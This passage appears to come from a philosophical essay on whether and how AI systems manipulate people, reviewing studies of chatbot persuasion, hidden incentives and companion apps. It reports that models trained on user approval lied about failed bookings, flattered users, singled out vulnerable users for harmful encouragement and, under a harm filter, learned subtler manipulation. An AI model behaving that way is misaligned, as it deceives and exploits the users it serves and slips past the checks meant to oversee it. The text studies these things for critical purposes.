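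About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. After the chatbot's third reply, the others saw a warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked each reply that used one of the tactics. Participants who clicked on a tagged reply could see which phrase contained the tactic, how it might be influencing them and what hidden incentive it might serve.

Participants rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. On average, their ratings moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting when there were no disclosures, and 3.3 points when there were. The 3.3 points may overstate the remaining influence, because the researchers offered people topics on which they had given their lowest ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer a second time. But this would affect both groups, so it can't explain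 the 12-point gap between them.

This is good evidence that most of the chatbot's influence depended on concealment. On the hidden influence account, it also matters whether the target could easily have become aware of the influence, and it seems that he often couldn't. Two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, and they agreed with each other only moderately. A language model given the same task agreed with them little more than chance would predict. The interface could identify the tactics only because it had access to the plan the chatbot made before each reply, and a company that wanted to manipulate its users would be unlikely to provide that access.

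However, we can't tell which part of the disclosure made the difference, because the interface revealed the aim and the technique together, warned people about the chatbot in general terms, and described what a healthier assistant would have done. We also can't tell whether the disclosure made people better at recognising bad reasons, because both groups talked to the same harmful chatbot and nobody saw these warnings attached to good advice. If the warnings would have made people resist an honest adviser just as strongly, they produced suspicion rather than better judgement. Some participants may also have been reluctant to admit that a chatbot had changed their minds after reading that it was manipulative.

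Disclosing the influence didn't always lead people to resist it. Participants who saw the disclosures offered no resistance in about 40% of their messages and questioned the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. They were much less likely than the other group to think that it meant well, but the groups differed less in whether they planned to follow its advice. Smith and colleagues also mention earlier research in which disclosure backfired, because people gave biased advice too much weight or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. For instance, a patient might agree to an operation because refusing would seem to accuse his surgeon of recommending it for the fee.

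The experiment also bears on the other half of the disclosure test, whether people would accept the influence if they knew about it. At the end, the researchers told everyone the chatbot's actual purpose and asked them to rate its advice again. Ratings fell in both groups, and on three of the five questions they fell more among people who hadn't already known about the manipulation. The chatbot therefore fails both halves of the test, because it loses most of its effect when people know what it is doing and they think less of its advice once they find out.

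The experiment shows that concealment can account for most of an influence's power, which is a reason to require disclosure even if manipulation is better defined by something other than concealment. It doesn't show that manipulation has to be hidden, because the influence it tested was designed to be secret. For the same reason, we can't use it to classify Irving's guilt trip or Adams's offers of a drink.

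### What makes a model more persuasive

A chatbot with a secret harmful aim clearly counts as manipulative under most accounts of manipulation, but it is less clear whether a system that changes people's minds by giving them a lot of facts does too.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers told each model which position to argue for and randomly assigned it one of eight persuasive strategies. They compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

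Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by 8.3 points, while models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Some psychological strategies did worse than the simple instruction to persuade, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of values the listener already holds. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average, although many people fear personalised persuasion most.

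The researchers also trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the user received the one with the highest predicted effect. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models. It made a small model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, which was much larger and more expensive.

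Most of the successful methods also made the models produce more checkable claims, and each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the same methods tended to reduce accuracy. A language model whose scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers rated 81% of claims across all the conversations as more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the researchers told it to concentrate on facts and 78% when it used other strategies. In the conditions that the researchers identified as most persuasive, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and about 30% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

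Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of producing so many claims than a method of persuasion. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones weren't more persuasive. The researchers also told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive, but this is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

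### Models against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with people who are unusually good at persuasion. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, a model or a person tried to change someone's opinion on a UK policy by exchanging written messages. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000. The table gives the average change in opinion compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the models moved people.

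| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they were still much less persuasive than the AI.

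When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it lost its lead and did only as well as the coached debaters. Without those limits, it had produced 294 words almost immediately, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The restricted AI also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. People rated it much lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but their ratings of how well they felt understood fell only about half as much.

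In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking to a professional canvasser raised them by about 7 pence. So the AI could affect people's actions as well as their stated opinions, at least when the stakes were small.

When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they found no lasting effect on willingness to give from either the canvassers or the AI.

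### Do many claims amount to good reasons?

These models made relevant claims and people changed their minds, which looks much more like rational persuasion than a guilt trip does. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of claims could matter for several reasons. Each claim might add some weight to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without assessing the individual claims.

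If either of the first two explanations is right, people are responding to the content of what the model tells them. If the third is right, they are using a rule of thumb. The rule can be reasonable, because someone who can give twelve good reasons for a policy often does have a better case than someone who can give only two. But it is a poor rule when the speaker can easily produce 37 claims for almost any position. We can't tell from the experiments which explanation is correct, so they don't establish that this kind of influence is rational persuasion.

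Many of the persuaders' claims in the 2026 experiments were inaccurate, and listeners were very bad at noticing. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. But accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, so false claims aren't an inevitable part of persuasion by AI.

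On the trickery account, it matters whether we judge mistakes by the influencer's standard or an objective one. Nobody told most of these models to mislead anyone, but a listener who accepts their false claims is still objectively mistaken. If those claims changed his mind, the influence worked partly by introducing mistakes, even if nobody intended them.

A model's facts can also be accurate but unfairly selected. The researchers gave the model a conclusion to defend, and this task didn't require it to present the best evidence against it. Fact-checkers who examine each claim separately can't detect such omissions, just as they would find nothing false in the example of the ten facts. Breakey would say that the model wrongs the listener if it withholds evidence he would find important and he has no reason to expect the omission.

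People also had little chance to check the claims during the conversation. Conversations in the 2026 experiments typically lasted 14 minutes and contained 37 claims, or one every 23 seconds, which is far too fast for anyone to look them all up. A patient given the same text on a printed sheet, with a week to decide, could check every claim, but in a live conversation he has to rely on the speaker. Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to question its claims. They note that opinions formed with little scrutiny tend to fade faster, and that the AI's effects didn't fade faster than the human persuaders' did, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

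Persuading people with a large number of claims isn't manipulation merely because it is effective or because a machine does it. But it looks like giving reasons while lacking the conditions that usually allow listeners to rely on the reasons they are given. A model that made fewer claims, gave people time to check them and mentioned the main objections would probably be less persuasive and much easier to defend.

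### Hidden aims and manipulative tactics

Google DeepMind has tried to measure manipulation separately from persuasion. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as influencing people's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". They distinguish harm in the process, which they think manipulation always involves, from harm in the outcome, which occurs only if the manipulation succeeds and leaves the person worse off. This definition avoids one difficulty with the EU's ban, because an attempt can count as harmful manipulation even if it causes no significant harm.

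To apply the definition, the researchers looked for eight tactics in what the model wrote: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, social pressure and false urgency. False promises are a clear sign of manipulation on almost any account, but an appeal to fear can be fair, as the health warning on a cigarette packet is. The total will therefore include some fair warnings unless the people counting also check whether the fear is warranted.

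The experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who made decisions about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some read a set of cards that favoured one option. Others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the goal without that instruction and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

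In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of the tactics when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Yet the two versions were often equally effective. On policy, both changed more beliefs and led more people to agree to sign a petition than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. On investments, both led more people to stake bonus money on their chosen strategy. The manipulative version was better at strengthening beliefs that people already held, but not at reversing them. On health, it reversed more beliefs than the other version, though neither significantly affected what people did.

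The cards were one-sided too, so these comparisons show how much a conversation adds to one-sided information. They don't show how far either version would have moved people who started with a balanced account.

Appeals to fear and guilt were also associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while maligning other groups was associated with more change in belief. The model may have used fear when people were already resisting, just as Irving turned to guilt when he ran out of reasons, so this result doesn't show that fear is ineffective.

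On the hidden influence account, both versions of the model were manipulating people, since both had a goal that the participants didn't know about. If we count manipulative tactics instead, the version with only a hidden goal seems fairly innocent, because more than 90% of its replies contained none. But counting tactics can miss some manipulation, since a salesman who pretends to give impartial advice can manipulate customers without frightening or flattering them.

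In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied hidden aims in everyday advice. They had 1,035 people in the UK and the US talk to GPT-4o about subjects such as loneliness, investing and online privacy. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but not what it was trying to achieve. In some conversations it had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making a lonely user more dependent on it. In others, the hidden incentive was meant to benefit the user or society. In the control group, the AI had no hidden incentive.

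People's ratings of a relevant belief changed by about 16 points out of 100 on average. This figure counts movement in either direction, including by people who moved away from the model's goal or put the slider in a slightly different place the second time. It isn't comparable with the 15.3 points in the disclosure experiment, which measured net movement towards the chatbot's goal. The standardised difference between ratings before and after the conversation was 0.15, which is small. Harmful incentives roughly doubled the odds of moving towards the harmful belief, which is better evidence that the hidden aim mattered. The researchers measured beliefs only immediately afterwards, so we don't know how long the changes lasted.

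The beneficial incentives are a useful test of the philosophical accounts. If a chatbot secretly encourages a lonely user to see more of his friends, this is still manipulation under the hidden influence account, as it was when friends planted articles about the calories in alcohol. It isn't manipulation under the trickery account unless the chatbot leads him into a mistake. The harmful version is manipulation under both accounts if it makes the user think that a chatbot can replace his friends.

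Shen and colleagues also ran several existing methods for judging manipulative or persuasive language on all the conversations. Those based on the courtroom dialogues in *CLAIM* and the film dialogues in MentalManip had almost no relation to how much people's beliefs changed. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated with belief change, and only weakly, at 0.14. These results don't count against the philosophical accounts, since none of them implies that manipulation works better than honest argument. They are a problem for anyone who wants a quick measurement, because we can't infer how much a conversation influenced someone by counting its manipulative phrases, or whether it was manipulative from how much that person's beliefs changed.

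### Would the system have argued the other side?

When we apply the counterfactual test to people, we usually have to guess what they would have argued if the reasons had been different. With an AI system, we can change its instructions and run the conversation again. Akbulut and colleagues in effect did this. They had the same model argue for a policy with some participants and against it with others, and recommend a safe fund to some and a risky one to others. The merits of the policies and funds stayed the same, so they can't have determined which side the model took.

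The models in the 2025 experiments fail for the same reason, since the researchers assigned their positions. They also fail the test of whether the persuader would have used the same method even if it did nothing to help the listener see his reasons. The researchers chose the strategies at random, and the system selected replies only by how much each was likely to change someone's opinion, regardless of whether it helped the listener understand the issue.

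The human debaters in the 2026 experiments did little better on the test. They voted on which positions to argue for, but they picked the ones they expected to argue most persuasively, not necessarily the ones they believed. The evidence may have influenced that choice somewhat, since a true position is often easier to defend. But after the vote, a debater who privately disagreed with a position had just as much to gain from arguing for it well, because her bonus depended on how much she changed people's views. A debater who argues an assigned side therefore fails the test for the same reason as a model that does so.

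She could drop an argument when she realised it was unsound and lose part of her bonus, and some debaters probably would. A model might do the same, depending on its training. Measurements of how far listeners' opinions moved can't show how often either dropped an unsound argument.

Failing the test doesn't always make someone a manipulator. Speakers at a public debate have much the same excuse as a defence lawyer, and an AI system could have it too, for example by announcing that it would present only the case for a policy and then offering an equally strong case against it. But the people in the hidden-incentive experiments had asked for advice and had no reason to think that their adviser was working for a particular outcome, so neither an AI nor a human adviser would have an excuse for treating them that way.

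Who chose the side also matters. Suppose a health agency tells a chatbot to argue for vaccination, and would change the instruction if the evidence changed. The chatbot would have argued for whatever the agency told it to, but the agency's choice responds to the reasons, so the two together do better on the test than the chatbot alone. This isn't true of a company that tells its chatbot to recommend whichever fund pays the highest commission, because the company's choice depends on the commission. In the experiments, the researchers assigned positions without regard to the evidence because they wanted to measure persuasion, so their results only show what a model does when someone gives it a side.

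We could run the test on an assistant that people already use by asking it to choose between two pension funds, then swapping the funds' fees and past returns and asking again. If it recommends the same fund both times, and nothing else about the funds explains the choice, it isn't responding to the saver's reasons, even if its claims are accurate.

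## Whether an AI system without intentions can manipulate

Suppose a pension company wants savers to move their money into one of its funds. A program writes fifty messages about the fund, shows each one to a thousand savers picked at random, and counts how many switch. It drops the worst messages, writes new ones that resemble the best, and runs the trial again the next week. After a few months, most savers see something like "Only three days left!", although there is no deadline. Nobody at the company wrote that sentence, and the program has no information about deadlines. Most definitions of manipulation refer to the influencer's intentions, so it is unclear whether anyone has manipulated these savers.

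### How selection picks a tactic

The program's only information about a message is how many people switched after receiving it. If 40 savers in a thousand switch after an explanation of the fees and 60 switch after the false deadline, the program selects the deadline. If 70 had switched after the explanation, the program would have selected that instead, and the same procedure would have produced an honest adviser. Selecting messages by their effect therefore favours manipulation only when it works better, which it sometimes does.

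Companies train language models in a similar way, by scoring a model's replies and adjusting the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. This can make even a rare tactic common. Suppose a model praises users' bad ideas once for every thousand times it criticises them, and each round of training doubles the odds of praise because users prefer it. After ten rounds the odds are 1,024 times higher, so the model praises bad ideas about half the time. After fifteen rounds it praises them about 97% of the time.

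Which tactics survive depends on the score:

- *Approval*, such as a thumbs-up, rewards whatever pleases the user at that moment, including things he would object to if he knew more.
- *Engagement*, such as time spent or messages sent, rewards whatever stops him from leaving.
- *Measured attitude change* rewards whatever moves his answer on a scale, as when the political persuasion system chose the reply with the highest predicted effect from at least twelve.

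None of these scores directly measures whether a reply is true or helps the user see his reasons. Truth can still matter indirectly, because a user who catches a lie will probably disapprove of it, but this protects him only if he catches it before giving feedback. A score for attitude change also leaves out how many manipulative tactics a reply uses, which Akbulut and colleagues counted separately.

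### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on its users' approval. The researchers started with a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all their test conversations. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations, then collected new ones.

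The experiments used four kinds of conversation. Some users told a chatbot therapist that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. Others asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. A third group asked whether to try something risky for the first time, and the last group asked about politics in a way that revealed their own views.

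Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The therapist encouraged drug use and violence. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The adviser left out the risks of what the user was considering, and the political chatbot agreed with even the most extreme opinions. Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

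It isn't very surprising that a model gives harmful replies when every user rewards them, so the more important experiment had only 2% of the therapist chatbot's users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It used descriptions of the users' characters to tell the two groups apart, even when the descriptions didn't call the vulnerable users gullible. Nobody had told it to look for vulnerable people, but treating the two groups differently earned the highest score. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, this model did no worse than the original.

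Williams and colleagues simulated all their users, and they call their set-up for risky advice unrealistic. Their argument depends only on a small minority of real people rewarding bad advice in some situations, which is plausible. They also found that harmful behaviour often carried over from one kind of conversation to another. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a paper about models that compete for audiences, cites related evidence that training on narrow, unsafe data can make a model harmful or deceptive elsewhere. It also describes training with simulated users as promising, so developers may well use the method outside the laboratory.

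Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six leading models for manipulation without training them further. They ran the models through 13,590 scenarios in six environments, ranging from negotiations to multi-step office work. They varied whether the instructions required honesty or permitted manipulation, how much the model stood to gain, and how hard the task was. The models' rankings by how often they manipulated were almost unrelated from one environment to another (an average correlation of 0.055). This fits better with tactics that depend on the situation than with a stable trait, like a person's dishonest character, because we would expect a stable trait to make some models rank high everywhere. The result can't show which part of training produced the tactics.

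### Flattery and farewells in products people use

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Because several things changed at once, the episode is weaker evidence about the cause than a controlled experiment would be. But it involved real users, and the suspected mechanism is the one that Williams and colleagues had tested.

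Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and many earn money from advertisements or subscriptions, so they have a reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one of six tactics, such as guilt, hints that the user would miss something, or refusing to let the user go. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support users' wellbeing, used none.

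The study's category of manipulation is fairly broad. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, but a human friend might innocently say "You're leaving already?" Excluding those replies, the rate falls to about a quarter.

Two experiments tested the effects. In the first, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye, and the chatbot gave one of six replies. In the second, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, on a scale up to 100. The table shows the averages.

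| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists solely for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

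Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five tactics. People didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. In 250 of the conversations that continued, De Freitas and colleagues found that 75.4% of the users repeated that they were leaving and 42.8% were being polite. One user asked "Are you threatening me?", which would count as a success on an engagement score.

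The hint about "one more thing" kept people in the conversation longest. It made them no more likely to quit than the neutral reply did, although they rated it as more manipulative. If a company selected replies for engagement and then dropped those that drove customers away, it would probably discard the reply about grabbing the user's arm and keep the hint. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the apps' replies arose from such selection, from developers' instructions or from some other part of training.

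### Does manipulation need an intention?

Baron holds that a manipulator intends to get someone to do something and cares too little about that person as an agent. Kate Manne agrees but thinks the intention can be unconscious. In her example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, and they feel guilty, although she has no conscious wish to make them feel that way. If Baron or Manne is right and the pension program has no intentions, even unconscious ones, it doesn't manipulate anyone.

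Wood, by contrast, thinks that advertising as an institution, and even the free market, can manipulate people by disrupting how they make choices, even when no person or group is the manipulator. Barnhill leaves the question open.

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken and colleagues, in a chapter of the collection edited by Jongepier and Klenk, use an example to show that if we drop the intention requirement, we need another in its place. Jane, who is superstitious about cracks in the pavement, mistakes a thin streak of mud for one, feels anxious and steps around it. The mud has given her a false belief and an unwarranted fear, but it hasn't manipulated her. They therefore propose that a behaviour or feature counts as manipulation only if its tendency to influence people in that way partly explains why it occurs.

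The mud does not meet this requirement, since it would look the same if nobody feared cracks. The false deadline does, as savers see it only because it worked on earlier savers. Joan's presents probably do too, since their tendency to make people feel guilty helps explain why she gives them. Intention seems to supply this connection in ordinary cases, where the influence is there because of what it does to people, but selection can produce it without a mind.

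The requirement does not fully define manipulation. If an honest explanation of the fees had won the trial, it would also be there because it worked. To distinguish that explanation from the false deadline, we still need something like Barnhill's condition that the influence makes people's beliefs, desires or emotions worse in some way.

The companion apps are a harder case. A model might say "Please don't leave" only because characters in the fiction it was trained on often say so. The reply's effect on users wouldn't then explain why the model gives it, so on this view it wouldn't be manipulation, even if it resembled a guilt trip. It could be manipulation if training on engagement had preserved the reply, or become manipulation later if the company noticed that the reply kept people talking and left it in for that reason.

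Pepp and colleagues also consider the possibility that machines don't really manipulate but that it is useful to talk as if they did. We say that a crime scene "suggests" a burglary without thinking that the scene has a mind. Similarly, calling a recommendation algorithm manipulative may help us criticise its developers and decide how to regulate it. Sven Nyholm, who wrote another chapter of the collection, likewise describes technology as exerting an influence that is like manipulation.

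They prefer to ask which concept of manipulation would be most useful. If we want to prevent repeated, systematic harm, we have good reason to use a concept that covers algorithms but little reason to extend it to stray mud. If the concept didn't require intention, regulators also wouldn't have to prove what was in someone's mind. A sceptic can reply that a definition's usefulness is no evidence that machines really manipulate. That is true, but the definition here is a proposal about how to use the word, so it doesn't need such evidence.

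On Klenk's view, manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator must aim to get someone to do, think or feel something, but doesn't have to intend to mislead anyone, so the view seems well suited to machines. The pension program has a target, but whether that counts as an aim is much the same question as whether the program has intentions. The company is easier to classify because it does aim to get savers to switch. It disregards whether its messages show them any reason to, so on Klenk's account it manipulates them.

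Klenk argues in *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) that technology can matter morally without intentions, because it shapes how people are inclined to respond. Generative AI invites people to experience its output as if an agent had produced it, even if they don't believe one did. That would explain why so many participants were polite to a chatbot that tried to keep them from leaving.

When a company knows its messages are false and keeps sending them, we can blame the designer and avoid the question about machines. This works less well for a developer who trains a chatbot on approval, sincerely hoping to make it helpful, and never discovers that it encourages 2% of its users to take drugs. The developer may be negligent, but on most accounts he hasn't manipulated those users. Yet a training process fitted the advice they received to their weaknesses. We would miss this if we only blamed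 the designer, but the approach of Pepp and colleagues identifies it.

### Which accounts still apply

Some versions of the trickery and reason-responsiveness accounts depend on the influencer's state of mind, while others describe only what the influence does. The booking assistant that questions the weather in New York after a failed booking illustrates the difference, if we assume it has no intentions of its own.

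| Account | Does it apply to the booking assistant? |
|---|---|
| Noggle (1996): trying to make someone fall short of the influencer's own ideals | No, because it isn't trying to do anything and has no ideals |
| Barnhill: influence that makes someone fall short of ideals | Yes |
| Noggle (2025): influence that operates by introducing a mistake | Yes, if we judge the mistake by an objective standard |
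| Hanna: intentional use of non-rational means that worsen deliberation | No |
| Gorin (2018): influence that deliberately fails to track reasons | Not strictly, though its influence does fail to track reasons |
| Renzo: intentional interference with responding to reasons | No |
| Klenk: careless influence | Only if the training target counts as an aim |

The hidden influence account doesn't apply either, because Susser and colleagues require someone to intend that the influence be hidden.

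A defender of the influencer's standard might look for the model's own standard in its written reasoning. Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot therapist write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user and rarely stated a harmful purpose. If we took this reasoning as the model's standard, we would have to conclude that the chatbot did not manipulate, just as Noggle's 1996 account implies that a self-righteous bully does not. Williams and colleagues also warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its replies. Both points favour an objective standard for machines.

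The counterfactual test also works on systems without intentions. To apply it to the booking assistant, we could keep the New York forecast the same and let the booking succeed. If the assistant mentioned the weather only when bookings failed, the weather wouldn't explain its advice.

### Small effects on many people

In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar think it is a mistake to focus on whether an algorithm manipulates each individual. They discuss systems that collect and use people's data to shape their behaviour, including targeted advertising and recommendations. A company can test several messages on each group and keep the most effective one without describing anyone's weaknesses. They accept that this can manipulate people, openly as well as secretly, but argue that most online advertising has little chance of changing any one person's behaviour.

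They think the larger danger is "stochastic manipulation", in which influence that probably won't affect any one person can still change what a large group does. If a message changes only one vote in 200, a campaign that reaches two million voters changes 10,000 votes, which could decide a close election.

Benn and Lazar argue that the individual voter's complaint is fairly weak. Someone who tries to manipulate you with little chance of success shows you less disrespect than someone who is sure to succeed, even if the attempt happens to work. The more serious complaint is that a few people have gained great power over everyone else, and only they can find out how well their influence works. Even ineffective influence does damage if citizens come to believe that their opponents have been manipulated and are no longer worth arguing with. Recommendation systems also direct people to human manipulators,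 whose material tends to be engaging.

This argument doesn't depend on whether a program has intentions. It also partly answers the ubiquity objection, since everyone uses charm, but hardly anyone can test it on millions of people. However, it doesn't separate manipulation from persuasion, because a company that could change 10,000 votes with sound arguments would have the same power over the election as one that changed them through manipulation.

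The premise that effects on individuals are small may also need revising. Benn and Lazar were writing mainly about advertisements and news feeds. In the 2026 persuasion trials, conversations with AI systems changed people's opinions considerably, although most of the effect faded and the trials measured stated opinions, not votes. If conversations affect real decisions nearly as much, individuals will have stronger complaints too.

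### Does the designer choose the influence?

The subway reply, that a crowded car doesn't excuse a deliberate shove, assumes that somebody chose to shove. But the pension program doesn't choose anything in the ordinary sense, and nobody at the company chose the false deadline.

Suppose Jones brings a machine into the crowded subway car instead of pushing his rival himself. The machine gives passengers small random pushes and repeats those that leave a rival on the platform. Jones doesn't choose any particular push, and he may not be watching when one succeeds. It would still be absurd for him to say that the crowd would have pushed people anyway, because he chose the rule that picks the pushes and chose it for its effect.

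A designer who selects messages by their effect is a chooser in this sense. She decides what counts as success and what to leave out of the score, even though she doesn't pick the tactic. She could have scored messages differently or checked the highest-scoring ones before sending them, so the fact that every message has some non-rational effect doesn't excuse her.

However, Jones wants his rivals to miss the train, whereas a developer who trains on approval may only want users to be satisfied. She is more like someone whose machine is meant to help passengers towards the doors but sometimes pushes them out. In that case, it matters what she could have foreseen. A developer in 2020 might reasonably have been surprised that a chatbot learned to target a small group of vulnerable users. Surprise is a much weaker excuse after the experiment by Williams and colleagues and OpenAI's experience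 with GPT-4o.

The subway reply therefore applies to designers, but it shows only that they are responsible for the influence they select. We still need one of the accounts in the table to decide whether that influence is manipulation.

### Training against a filter for clear cases

The standard reply to the vagueness objection is that clear cases remain clear even if others are doubtful. In practice, we also find it reassuring to think that doubtful cases are fairly uncommon. They may be uncommon among human persuaders, who usually have no reason to aim for the boundary between persuasion and manipulation, but a system trained to influence people while avoiding whatever a filter flags as manipulation may produce them more often.

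Suppose the filter scores each possible reply by how manipulative it looks and removes every reply above some limit. Training then favours the remaining replies that typically earn the most approval. If approval keeps rising with the score, training favours replies at the limit. If approval peaks well below the limit, because users dislike anything pushy, the filter doesn't change which replies training favours.

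In the series of surgeons, a filter that caught only the invented telephone call and the repeated shaming would still let through the seventh surgeon, who remarks that the patient's children would surely want him to go ahead. If more pressure produced more consent, training a system to get consent would make it act like her rather than like the surgeon who hands over a printed sheet.

Williams and colleagues provide some direct evidence for this. Before each round of training, they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations that it judged harmful. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that rated harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, it stopped the assistant from learning to lie about failed bookings, but the assistant learned to steer people away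 from booking instead. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the models still learned to behave harmfully, although they had trained only on borderline cases that the filter had judged harmless.

But "borderline" here means only that the filter let the conversation through, not that it would be hard to classify once we knew all the facts. The remark about New York's weather looks harmless to someone who reads only the conversation, but few people would find it hard to classify once they learned that the booking had just failed and that the assistant was concealing this. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can push a model towards manipulation that is harder to detect. We can reasonably infer, though the experiment doesn't show, that filtering also pushes models towards truly borderline cases, since a filter is likely to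 be least reliable where people disagree.

Human persuaders respond to rules in a similar way. An advertiser who may not lie will look for true statements that mislead. Training can lead an AI system to make such statements without anyone looking for a loophole, and the system can make them across millions of conversations.

Researchers could test the inference by training one model with a filter and one without, then showing people both models' replies along with all the relevant facts, including any failed bookings. If people still disagreed more about the filtered model's replies, filtering would have produced more borderline cases as well as better-hidden ones.
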